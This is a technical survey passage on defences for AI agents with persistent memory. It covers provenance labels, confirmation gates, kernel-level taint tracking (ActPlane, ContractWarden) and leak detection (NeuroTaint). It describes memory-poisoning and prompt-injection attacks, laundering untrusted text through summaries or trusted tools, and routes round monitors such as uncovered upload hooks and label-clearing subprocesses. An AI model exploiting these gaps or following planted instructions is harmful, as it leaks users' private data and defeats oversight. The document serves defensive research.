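*MemLineage* reports a scripted comparison that tested 13 legitimate but sensitive actions in conversations that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A label on the whole conversation blocked all 13. MemLineage's rules for individual arguments rejected the attacker's value in every case and still allowed 9 of the actions to complete. In a related test, giving the agent no access to the memory stopped the attacks but also made all four harmless tasks fail.

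These results support using finer labels for actions with short, separate arguments, such as an account number or an address. They are less relevant to file writes, where the main argument is the entire text and still needs the label of the whole conversation. Rules for individual arguments can protect only the file's name and destination.

The two approaches can also work together. A session's label disappears when the session ends, so anything the agent saves needs its own label. A conservative harness could give each saved item the label of the session that produced it, and avoid spreading labels needlessly by choosing which items to load in the next session. Ana's agent could start with only trusted notes and open the others when a task requires them.

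### Confirmation in PerMIT

Another way to limit the spread is to keep untrusted memory out of the conversation until someone approves it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats text as trusted only if the user typed it or confirmed its exact wording. It treats everything from web pages, tools and files as untrusted.

In PerMIT, the main model gets the text of a trusted memory but only a reference to an untrusted one, much like the variables in FIDES. A second model, which has no tools, can search the untrusted memories and summarise them in a fixed format. The summary stays untrusted when PerMIT saves it, so rewording the content doesn't make it trusted.

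The main model has to go through a confirmation gate before it can release an untrusted value or use it in a sensitive call. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. In Ana's case, it would show the outside address and the web page it came from next to her request to summarise the notes, so she would have a fair chance of noticing that she never asked to use that address.

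Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees and checked the core of both proofs by computer. One is that every argument in a sensitive call is either text the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. The other concerns the main model's behaviour. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that are identical except for their untrusted content. Let $\mathrm{DT}$ be everything the gate displayed and the decisions it received, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ everything the main model did. Then

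$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

Untrusted text can therefore change what the agent does only through what the gate shows. The proofs require that the harness labels sources correctly, that stored text doesn't change, and that the display is accurate. They hold even if the person or model at the gate makes bad decisions, but they don't protect against the effects of those decisions.

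A confirmation also covers more than the action the user was asked about, because it is tied to a value and a tool but not to a task, a time or the other arguments. If Ana confirms the outside address for one harmless email, the agent can later send any other email there without asking about the address again. Louck's design avoids this by making each approval work only once, for one exact action, but the user then gets more requests.

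In tests, PerMIT stopped every Trojan Hippo attack. These attacks plant a dormant instruction in memory and activate it in a later session. The tests used self-verification and lightweight verifiers at the gate, so they don't show how carefully a busy person would read the requests.

Groups can also share confirmations, so that once enough users have confirmed an item for a tool, others can use it without checking it themselves. In a trial with up to 90 agents and no people, none of the directly planted attacks received enough confirmations to be shared this way. That is encouraging for shared notes, but agents that run on the same model may all miss the same attack, and their approvals would then be counted separately even though they amount to a single check.

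### Does Louck's theorem apply to MemLineage?

Fei and colleagues cite Louck as proving that no defence based on content or lineage is sound against laundering. If that proof covers every record of ancestry, MemLineage can't be made safe against laundering.

Louck considers three ways to launder text: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several entries that seem to confirm each other. A defence assigns each memory a level of authority. Louck calls the defence malleable if one of these steps can raise that level without the consent of the user or a trusted source. The paper has three theorems:

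- A defence that decides from the content, or from ancestry links derived from the content, is malleable and allows an attack.
- Without a label for the item's origin, set when the agent saves it, an attack is possible.
- A defence is safe if it uses such a label and lets untrusted content trigger an important action only after a fresh approval from the user or confirmation by at least two independent trusted sources.

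A program verified these claims by checking every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the third theorem to larger systems with a partly manual argument. All the guarantees assume that a monitor correctly identifies each item's origin from the channel it arrived through, and that the attacker can't forge this label.

In Louck's model, a rewrite can change an item's text and its ancestry links but never its origin. The first theorem, that a defence relying on those links is unsafe, follows almost immediately. The theorem therefore applies to MemLineage only where an attacker's text can remove or weaken a link.

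| How MemLineage gets its links | Can a rewrite remove one? | Does the first theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| a second model estimates each parent's influence | yes, by lowering the estimate | yes |
| coarse method, with some parents missing | the link was never there | yes, in effect |
| coarse method, with every parent recorded | no | not to summaries |

With the coarse method, the link depends on which entries the harness gave the model, so rewording the content can't break it. However, MemLineage's software doesn't fully meet the condition in the last row, because its automatic mode lists only the results of the latest memory search as parents. If the agent finds an untrusted entry, runs another search and then writes a note, the untrusted entry may still be in the conversation without being listed as a parent.

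Louck's own system, TMA-NM, needs the same information because it treats a summary as being only as trustworthy as its least trusted source. The important difference is whether the harness records a link or a model infers it, and both designs can use recorded links.

Louck tested a simple rule modelled on MemLineage, not the system itself, so the experiments don't settle the question. The rule allowed an action unless it found a link to an untrusted source, and summaries got past it in 78% of cases. When Louck changed the rule to refuse unclear cases, no summaries got through, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose sources were unclear. MemLineage's strict setting has the same tradeoff.

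Attacks in which a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text are harder to stop. They got past both versions of the rule in 74% of cases. *MemLineage* acknowledges that a genuine tool can return an attacker's text, but its three main attacks don't include this case. TMA-NM marks a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs were untrusted. MemLineage could adopt that rule by recording a tool's inputs as parents of its output. Neither system would catch an attacker's text that a tool fetches by itself, such as from Ana's inbox, unless the administrator had left that tool off the list of trusted sources.

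Across eight models, TMA-NM blocked all 192 attacks by each laundering route, while an average of 68% succeeded against an agent without a defence. It also allowed every legitimate action that two independent sources confirmed. In a smaller test, Louck compromised two "independent" sources that relied on the same provider, and 67% of attacks got past a version that counted sources without checking their independence.

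TMA-NM guards actions such as payments and messages, but not what the agent writes in an answer. If next month's session copies a false launch date from an untrusted note into a report, TMA-NM runs no check. The report's integrity label would be the only warning to its readers.

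## How can a leak to shared storage be blocked?

An integrity label only warns the people who open a file. A reader set can keep the file away from the wrong people, provided a program compares it with the destination before the agent writes anything. Costa and colleagues apply the same test to emails, group chats and any other channel: everyone who can read the channel must be allowed to read the data. For a file $x$ and a folder $d$, the rule is

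$$\text{audience}(d) \subseteq \text{readers}(x)$$

Writing data to a shared folder leaks it if even one person who can open the folder isn't permitted to read the data. Some permitted readers may be unable to open the folder, which is harmless.

### Four responses to a failed check

Only Ana and Ben may read `summary.md`. Suppose Ana's agent tries to save it in a project folder that Chen, a contractor, can also open. The check fails because

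$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}, \text{Chen}\} \not\subseteq \{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\}$$

The harness can respond in four ways:

| Response | What Chen can read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| refuse the write | nothing | the task fails |
| save the file in a folder that only Ana and Ben can open | nothing | Ana thinks Chen has the file |
| remove the private part | what is left | something private stays in |
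| ask the owner to declassify | the whole file | the owner approves without looking |

The harness can redirect the file without anyone's approval, since the new folder passes the check. It should tell Ana about the redirect, because Chen may be the person who needed the summary.

If the agent deletes the two private paragraphs from `summary.md`, the rest keeps its label because a model that had read the notes wrote it. The harness could instead have a model write a new summary from the web page alone, or release only values that ordinary code can check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) takes the second approach, with releases such as a time interval, a file path or one choice from a fixed list. A model may propose the value, but trusted code has to validate it, and free-text explanations stay restricted. Chen could then receive the launch date but not a paragraph explaining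 why it moved.

### Checking every write and share

A harness could instead tell the model to ask for consent before it shares anything private. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how this can fail with shared documents. In their tests, an outsider invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork and wrote private information into the page without asking for consent. Under one of the strictest consent prompts, 52.2% of the sensitive items leaked.

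Their own system, FlowSeal, cut this to 0.5%. It intercepts every write and share call in ordinary code, so it doesn't rely on the model to identify sensitive calls. A call goes ahead if the data's owner has approved the recipient, and fails if the owner has blocked them. For any other recipient, a second model compares the proposed text with the protected records that the agent has read, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". The second model doesn't see the conversation, so the outsider's story can't influence it directly. The agent can also ask the owner for consent or request a redacted version. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both.

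Across all the tests, FlowSeal let through at most 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. However, none of the harmless tasks required sensitive information, so these figures don't measure how well FlowSeal handles sharing that the owner would want. Prompt injection was also out of scope.

FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality has an exception for cases where the second model wrongly answers "safe". A strict reader-set check has no such exception, but it would stop the agent from giving Chen even a train timetable if the agent had read the notes first. FlowSeal blocks harmless work less often, but with some risk of error.

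### When Chen joins the folder later

Suppose that only Ana and Ben can open the folder when the agent saves `summary.md`. Three days later, Ana adds Chen to the folder to share a floor plan.

| Day | Event | Who can open the folder | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | the agent saves `summary.md` | Ana, Ben | allowed |
| Thursday | Ana adds Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen | no check runs |
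| Friday | the agent updates `summary.md` | Ana, Ben, Chen | refused |

Chen has been able to read Monday's version since Thursday. The harness refuses Friday's update, but that doesn't take the earlier version away.

To prevent this, the store has to treat a new member as a release of every file in the folder. It should admit a person $p$ only if

$$p \in \bigcap_{x \in d} \text{readers}(x)$$

One restricted file is then enough to keep Chen out until Ana moves it. The harness can't enforce this alone, because Ana may add Chen through the store's website. FlowSeal would intercept a share call that the agent made, but not one that Ana made herself. Kravchenko and colleagues likewise say that APPA's model of recovery doesn't cover certain outside changes, including a widened access list.

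Chen could also join between the check and the write. The harness could therefore send the store the version of the member list it checked, so that the store can reject the write if the list has changed.

Labels that name groups behave differently because the readers they allow change with the group's membership. If the folder and the label on `summary.md` both refer to the group `launch`, adding Chen to that group adds him to the allowed readers of both, and the check still passes. That is correct only if the person who manages the group knows that membership also gives access to Ana's notes.

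### How ActPlane blocks an operation

Checks on tool calls miss files that a script writes by itself. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces rules in the Linux kernel with eBPF. Each rule connects a source, such as a file or a program, to a target operation, such as a write or a network connection. It also includes a reason, which the agent sees when it breaks the rule.

One of their examples is that data read from `.env` must not reach the network. Projects often keep passwords and keys in a file of this name. In ActPlane's rule language, the policy could look roughly like this:

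```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-env-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Data from .env must stay on this machine."
```

A process that reads `.env` gets the label `SECRET`. If it later tries to open a connection, the kernel blocks the attempt before the connection is made. The label also spreads to files the process writes and programs it starts, so copying `.env` under another name doesn't remove the restriction. Instead of `block`, a rule can use `kill`, which ends the process after the operation, or `notify`, which only informs the agent.

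ActPlane stores each object's labels as a 64-bit number, with one bit for each label. When information moves from one object to another, the kernel combines the two numbers with a bitwise OR, which keeps every 1 from either number. If a process with the label 01 reads a file with the label 10, the process ends up with 11.

ActPlane has no reader sets, but a program could translate them into these bits. Suppose label $k$ marks files with the reader set $R_k$. An audience $A$ fits inside the intersection of several reader sets exactly when it fits inside each of them, so every folder $d$ needs only one fixed number $F_d$. It has a 1 for each label whose reader set leaves out someone in the folder's audience. If $m$ is the number on the process, the write may go ahead only when

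$$m \mathbin{\text{AND}} F_d = 0$$

Say that 01 marks files for Ana and Ben, and 10 marks files for Ana and Chen. A process that has read only the notes has $m = 01$:

| Folder's audience | $F_d$ | $m$ AND $F_d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 10 | 00 | allowed |
| Ana, Ben, Chen | 11 | 01 | refused |

This gives the same answers as the reader-set rule for up to 64 different reader sets. The program must still be notified when Chen joins a folder, because it has to recompute $F_d$.

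### Rules that an agent can add

ActPlane lets agents write some of their own rules. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 74% of the policies with an effect on the system depended on the project or the current task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone works out which command runs the tests, and the agent is usually in a good position to do that.

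A privileged process loads the most important rules before the agent starts. A child process tree inherits them all and may add more:

$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) + \text{local}(D)$$

The kernel rejects any addition that would remove or weaken an inherited rule, as well as any new label that would satisfy an exception in that rule. Ana's agent could therefore confine a helper to a `drafts` folder, but it couldn't lift the rule on `.env`. If a web page misled the agent, the agent might add no rules of its own, but the inherited rules would still apply.

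### ActPlane's results

The test used 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, an agent generated five traces of realistic coding work, or 190 in total. Two of the five followed the rule, and three broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one behind a command that looked harmless. The tested agent then continued each trace for up to five more steps, and a language model judged whether the system had handled the case correctly.

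| System | Correct decisions | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Wrong interventions (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a model that screens each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that never intervened would be right on the 76 compliant traces, or 40%. One that always intervened could reach 60% but would be unusable. The alternatives scored between these two, so they added little in this test, while ActPlane scored clearly above 60%.

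ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. It also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, almost always because a rule was too broad. The researchers had designed these traces to fall close to the boundary of each rule, so wrong interventions may be less common in ordinary work.

Without the explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent corrected itself after only 31.4% of those detections, compared with 97.7% when it received explanations. A harness that refuses to save `summary.md` should therefore tell the agent that Chen can open the folder, so that the agent can choose another folder.

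These results call for caution because the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and two of the three kinds of violation use routes that checks on tool calls can't detect. That is a fair test of ActPlane's purpose, but it guarantees a large gap between ActPlane and those checks. People reviewed the cases that the judging model had flagged and 50 others, and agreed with every judgement. The rules came mostly from ordinary software development. In the larger collection of 607 rules, fewer than 1% of the clauses concerned the network, so the test is weak evidence of how many leaks ActPlane would stop.

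A second test, closer to that question, used 361 workplace tasks that invited unsafe actions, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%). The 28 it missed included uploads through WebDAV, a protocol for storing files on a web server. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but its hooks didn't cover the route these uploads took. A rule about writes to a local folder would likewise miss an upload to a cloud drive, so the harness or the store has to check that route.

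ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9%. It slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5% with 32 rules and by up to 8.4% with 100. No rule was triggered during these measurements.

### Can a fresh subprocess clear a label?

Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess when labels build up and block too much, and they say this clears the inherited labels. But they also say that a process passes its labels to its children and that labels never disappear by default, so a subprocess started by a process that has read `.env` should have the same label.

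The two statements fit together if an unlabelled program, such as the harness, starts the new process. Suppose the harness runs a command to print `.env`, and after it exits, runs a second command to upload a file. The second command inherits from the harness, not from the first command, so it starts without a label. But the model has now read the passwords and can put them in the second command.

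This route closes if the harness gets the label too, as it would under Agent-Warden's exit rule, but then a fresh subprocess clears nothing.

Starting a new process is safe only if the conversation is new too. A trusted program outside the labelled process tree would have to start both and pass on nothing that came from `.env`. This doesn't declassify anything, because the new session has never had access to the secret.

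### ContractWarden and ClawLess

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, leave the limits to a person. The team, several of whom also worked on Agent-Warden, has the user list the files and folders that matter. A model may suggest one of three settings for each, but the user confirms every choice:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks access.
- `no_egress` lets the agent read the file, but then cuts off the network for the process and for everything its data reaches.

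A launcher holds the agent's process back until the kernel has installed these settings, so no untrusted code can run first. The kernel checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, because a program may connect to a server before it reads the private file. The tested version of ActPlane did not check attempts to send data, so a rule like the one for `.env` might not stop data from leaving over a connection that was already open.

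ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests, and ActPlane passed 9 of the 19 tests outright. Cui and colleagues don't present this as a ranking, because they derived the tests from ContractWarden's own goals and ran ActPlane only once on each. On file-heavy workloads, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer. ActPlane added 33% to 61% in the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical computer. These figures are far above those from ActPlane's own evaluation because the workloads did almost nothing but open and read files, while a real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

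ContractWarden can't make exceptions for particular destinations. With `no_egress` on `notes.md`, the agent couldn't upload `summary.md` even to an online folder that only Ana and Ben can open. The restriction also spreads through pipes, which harnesses commonly use to read a command's output. A harness that received the notes this way apparently could no longer contact a model on another company's servers, so the agent would stop. The tests didn't include realistic agent work, so they don't show how often this would happen.

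Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, start from a harsher assumption, that every agent will eventually turn malicious. Their main rule for leaks depends on time. For a sensitive file $e_f$ and an outgoing connection $e_s$,

$$\text{Read} \in P(e_f, \text{Agent}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\, \neg\, \text{Write} \in P(e_s, \text{Agent})$$

Here $P$ gives the agent's permissions and $\Box$ means "from then on". Once the agent has read the file, it may never write to the connection again. The agent keeps its network access until it reads the file, which a fixed rule couldn't allow. ClawLess also has a "Visible" permission that lets the agent refer to a password or key without seeing its contents.

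ClawLess also runs a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to find settings that contradict the policies. For example, it would catch a developer's setting that lets the agent run downloaded scripts outside the sandbox. The solver doesn't prove that the enforcement software works. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of security, speed or completed tasks, so ClawLess is best read as a design.

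| System | Who sets the limits | Can it allow Ben's folder but not Chen's? | Measured tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | whoever loads the first rules; the agent may add more | yes, with separate rules for each destination | yes |
| ContractWarden | a person, for each listed file or folder | not for online folders | yes |
| ClawLess | the developer | not with the rule above, if it covers all outgoing connections | none |

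### Who should be able to declassify?

The agent shouldn't decide whether Chen may read `summary.md`, because it has read text from a stranger who may want the file released. Even without an attacker, it may not consider who is asking. In one test in *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents that work together in companies, agents handled requests from other agents for personnel, financial or security data. They could ask whether the requester was authorised but did so in only 6 of 90 episodes, and they never asked who the requester was or what it was allowed to see. The researchers had told these agents to trust their colleagues, so the result shows a weakness under poor conditions rather than a typical rate.

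The FIDES policies that accept any trusted decision offer a partial safeguard, which Costa and colleagues call robust declassification. If only trusted information influenced a release, the release was probably intentional, and a stranger's web page can't have triggered it. But this wouldn't have prevented the screenshot leaks, which involved no untrusted text.

The people whose data it is should therefore decide whether to declassify it. If Ben wrote half of `notes.md`, Ana's consent alone may not be enough. The agent can still prepare the request. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed system layer for agents, a person can approve a single release. The approval applies only to the exact content, destination and version of the source file, and expires at a deadline. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the data went out, the approval counts as used. The source keeps its label throughout,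 so the next request needs a new approval. Kravchenko and colleagues also fix in advance which recipients each approver may allow.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, they ask the user to approve individual calls, without ever lowering the data's label.

An approval can be narrower than a whole file. *MNC* (2026) describes a contract for each disclosure, which for Chen might look like this:

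| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| purpose | booking a venue |
| recipient | Chen |
| permitted content | the launch date |
| lifetime | until Friday |
| where it may go next | the venue's booking form |
| may an agent save it to memory? | no |

Anything an agent derives from the date may have stricter terms than the date itself, but not looser ones. These terms bind only software that enforces them, so Chen can still remember the date after Friday and tell anyone.

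Endorsing a file needs a separate decision from releasing it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for agents and their conversations in which endorsing a secret value leaves it secret. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data led the program to perform it, so instructions on a web page can't make the page trusted by getting the agent to endorse it. If Ana releases `summary.md` to Chen without endorsing it, the copy in Chen's folder should keep the label "untrusted", because Chen's agent may read it next.

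### Leaks that labels don't cover

Even a correct check on every write leaves other ways to learn something about the notes. Costa and colleagues exclude the order of tool calls, the timing of actions and the length of network messages from their guarantee. Kravchenko and colleagues also exclude timing, and Zheng and colleagues exclude side channels in general.

In shared storage, people who can't open a file may still see its name, size and modification time. Anyone who sees a file called `client-has-not-signed.md` in the folder listing learns that the client hasn't signed. A harness that labels every argument of a tool call can catch this leak, because it applies the conversation's label to the name as well as the text. A system that labels only the contents will miss it. Blocking the write doesn't always prevent the leak either. In tests by Cui and colleagues, ActPlane sometimes left an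 empty file behind when it blocked the creation of a new one, and that file's name could still reveal the information.

An agent can also leak information without writing anything private. Shim and colleagues found that an agent could reveal which private records were real by what it declined to change in a shared document. FlowSeal tries to catch such leaks by comparing the proposed edit with the protected records, but this relies on a model's judgement. Its second model also gives no reasons for a refusal, because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

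A store can narrow some of these channels by choosing file names itself, hiding files from people who can't open them, and publishing changes at fixed times. This is probably more than a company needs for ordinary mistakes like the screenshot uploads. It matters more if the agent is hostile, as *ClawLess* assumes, because such an agent could look for any remaining channel. A rule against outgoing connections wouldn't stop it from leaking data through the name of a file in a shared folder.

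## How can a leak be found afterwards?

A wrong label or an unmonitored upload route can let private text into shared storage without any check failing. To find the leak afterwards, Ana can search shared folders for anything that resembles `notes.md`, or she can trace a suspicious file back through the logs to its sources. A content search needs no logs, but it often fails when the text has changed form. Tracing can still work in that case, but only if the right logs already exist.

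### Searching for the content

The simplest search compares the hash of `notes.md` with the hashes of the files in the shared folder, but it finds only exact copies. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes methods that give two files a similarity score between 0 and 1. These methods break each file into small features, such as short runs of bytes, and count the features that the two files share.

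The score can measure how alike two files are (resemblance) or whether one includes the other (containment). Let $N$ be the set of features in the notes and $R$ the set in a long report. One way to write the scores is

$$\text{resemblance} = \frac{|N \cap R|}{|N \cup R|} \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|N \cap R|}{|N|}$$

If the notes have 40 features and a report with 1,000 features includes all of them, the resemblance is only 0.04 but the containment is 1. A search for leaked passages should therefore use containment.

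Companies usually run such searches with data loss prevention (DLP) software. Fortinet's *DLP techniques* lists fingerprints of important documents, searches for exact values from a protected database, and scans for content that fits a description. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* describes a fingerprint as a pattern of words from a template, such as an empty form, which the software uses to find documents based on that template. Microsoft's software supports partial matches and covers email, shared files, chats and devices. Template fingerprints suit standard forms better than `notes.md`, which has no template. A scan for secrets looks for strings with a known format, such as the keys to a particular online service. It can't recognise a confidential launch date, which looks like any other date.

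A program can look for paraphrases by comparing meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But two texts written independently about the same launch will also get similar lists.

The table shows how each method would probably fare with Ana's notes:

| Method | Verbatim copy | Paraphrase | Screenshot | Encrypted archive |
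|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact hash | only a copy of the whole file | no | no | no |
| document fingerprint | yes, often including excerpts | only if much of the wording remains | only after text recognition | no |
| secret-pattern scan | only secrets in a known format | only if the secret is unchanged | only after text recognition | no |
| planted marker | if the copied part includes it | if the marker survives | if the marker is visible, after text recognition | not until someone unpacks it |
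| similarity of meaning | yes | often | only after text recognition | no |
| provenance graph | yes, if the log is complete | yes, if the log is complete | yes, if the log includes the capture | yes, if the log includes the packing |

Breitinger and colleagues also mention perceptual hashes, which match images that look alike. If Ana already has a leaked screenshot, these hashes could find more copies of it, but they can't connect a picture of the notes to a text file.

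Microsoft's DLP software can't scan the contents of encrypted files but can restrict attachments that have a password, according to C# Corner, a community site for developers. Such a rule would catch an encrypted archive of Ana's notes, but also every harmless archive that has a password.

### Planted markers

Ana could add a made-up supplier to `notes.md`. If the name turns up in a shared folder, the text almost certainly came from her notes, because nobody else had a reason to write it. Security teams call such a marker a canary token or honeytoken. It gives few false alarms, but it helps only if the agent copies the name, and a summary of the launch plan might leave out a minor supplier.

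Some canary tokens contact a server when someone opens the document. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that this fails if the reader is offline or if a service removes active content, as AI services typically do. They instead hide an identifier in the text itself, for example by replacing ordinary spaces with lookalikes or inserting zero-width characters. The identifier survives copying and pasting. A filter at the AI service checks for it before the model reads the text, so the scheme depends on the provider taking part.

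In tests, the filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine clean-up. Raz and colleagues also generated decoy documents whose wording carries the identifier. The filter still recovered 97% of identifiers from these after edits meant to remove the marks, although a poor combination of hiding methods cut this to 0%. The wording method can't mark Ana's existing notes, because a language model has to write the document. Hidden characters can be added to the notes, but a paraphrase would normally remove them.

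*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) gives a rough idea of how markers fare under rewording, though its aim is to detect whether a model has trained on a text. At paraphrasing levels of 10%, 50% and 100%, 91%, 62% and 31% of the markers survived. If files behaved similarly and each marker survived independently, the chance that at least one of five markers survived a full paraphrase would be

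$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84$$

The chance is probably lower for a summary, which leaves out content as well as rewording it.

Fake credentials can serve as markers too. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the model sees only fake credentials, while the tools get the real ones from a separate store. A fake credential in the model's output reveals an attempted leak. However, the design doesn't cover credentials in the arguments of tool calls, where an agent normally puts the text of a file it writes.

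### Tracing a file backwards

*Minos* (2026) describes searching backwards through a kernel provenance graph, like the one CamFlow builds, as a standard method for investigating attacks on computers. An investigator starts at the suspicious file, finds the process that wrote it, then finds what that process had read, and repeats these steps. If an encrypted archive turns up in a shared folder, the graph can show that the packing program had opened `summary.md`, even if nobody can open the archive.

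*Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies the same idea to the arguments of tool calls. It records which earlier calls supplied each value and measures the value's depth, which is the number of untrusted sources in a row that led to it. For example, if an untrusted search result supplied the address of an untrusted web page, and that page supplied an email recipient, the recipient has a depth of 2. If Agent-Sentry can't find a value's source in the record, it marks the source as unknown and treats it as hostile.

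*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), designed for investigations after an incident, has strict rules for what counts as a link. It accepts a link if the harness named one event as the parent of another, if two events share a call number, or if the harness recorded which field of a source went into which argument. Neither timing nor similar wording is enough. AgentTriage also distinguishes an attempted write from a completed one, so a request to write `summary.md` doesn't prove that the file reached the folder.

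AgentTriage gives no conclusion when the required evidence is missing. It doesn't rely on a language model's judgement and always produces the same diagnosis from the same log and rules, so another investigator can check it. In 85.8% of 120 test cases, it got the whole diagnosis right, with the necessary evidence. About 3.6% of its claims lacked support. Ying and colleagues warn that it can't detect events that the harness never reported. It may also find no recorded link between a sentence in Ana's notes and a paraphrase of it in `summary.md`.

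### How NeuroTaint finds a flow

NeuroTaint combines recorded links with comparisons of wording and meaning. One example in *Ghost in the Agent* involves a confidential financial forecast and two sessions. On day 1, an agent saves a note that revenue for a project called Atlas will be $84.6 million. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and a new session retrieves the note and writes the figure into the report. NeuroTaint connects the two sessions as follows:

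1. It builds a provenance graph from the logs. Each tool call becomes a node with its arguments, its session and any taint labels. The administrator specifies which tools are sources and which are sinks.
2. When the agent saves the forecast, NeuroTaint stores the labels as metadata beside the text. It also saves the graph to disk at the end of the session. On day 4 it loads both, so the retrieved note still has its original source. Retrieving the note doesn't trigger an alert.
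3. When the agent writes the report, NeuroTaint compares the text with every tainted source that the graph connects to it. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. Finally, it compares the report with small chunks of the source, because one leaked paragraph can have little effect on the score for a long document.
4. If none of these comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model judge whether the agent would still make the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

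The counterfactual test isn't needed in the forecast case, because the revenue figure reappears in the report. An example that does need it is a fake policy email that makes an agent forward other messages to an outsider. The forwarded messages contain nothing from the policy email, but the agent wouldn't have sent them without it.

The test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. The test also removes one source at a time, so if two sources contain the same fact, it could clear both. Xu and colleagues found this problem with removing inputs.

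The added marker has a weakness as well. NeuroTaint adds it at the end of a document, so it should be lost when a summary cuts off the end of a long document, although *Ghost in the Agent* claims that it survives.

NeuroTaint runs its analysis after the agent has finished, but it has to add markers and save labels while the agent works, and it can't recover them for a session that ran without it. It also gets its events from tool calls, so it wouldn't record that `make-summary` had opened the notes.

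### NeuroTaint's results

The researchers found no benchmark that labelled whether information from a source had reached a sink, so they built one, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios across 20 frameworks (software kits for building agents), and the source influences the sink in half of the scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and counted a flow as detected if at least three runs flagged it.

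Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, recall is the share of real flows that the system finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The comparison between NeuroTaint and FIDES is weak because FIDES enforces rules during a run and wasn't designed to audit logs. It also erases its labels when a run ends, so it found only 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, while NeuroTaint found 28. FIDES is designed to treat any path from a source to a sink as a possible flow, which explains most of its false alarms.

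A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, so beating 0.522 is little evidence that a detector works well. On four frameworks, FIDES raised no alerts in any of the 80 scenarios, which suggests that its setup didn't suit them. Those frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

TaintBench also closely matches NeuroTaint's design. It has a group of scenarios for each kind of evidence NeuroTaint looks for, including 15 for exact markers and 40 for the counterfactual test. The researchers fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, which prevents some bias. But an independent benchmark might contain flows that none of NeuroTaint's steps can detect, such as flows through images, which were out of scope.

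On two existing benchmarks, the systems were nearly tied:

| Benchmark | NeuroTaint F1 | FIDES F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ToolEmu, 79 selected cases | 0.760 | 0.760 |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu label unsafe actions, not flows of information, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main purpose. Results on them still show that NeuroTaint's large lead is specific to TaintBench.

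NeuroTaint's measured recall also depends on the agent's model. It fell to 0.547 when TaintBench was run with Claude Opus 4.6. The drop may not mean that NeuroTaint missed more leaks, because stronger models sometimes stopped before the harmful call, and the benchmark still counted those scenarios as flows that NeuroTaint should have found.

### How many alerts would be real?

Half of the TaintBench scenarios contain a flow, but leaks are probably much rarer in ordinary work. Suppose one write in 1,000 is a leak. NeuroTaint raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 scenarios without a flow, or 8%. At that rate, the share of alerts that are real would be

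$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.935}{0.001 \times 0.935 + 0.999 \times 0.08} \approx 0.012$$

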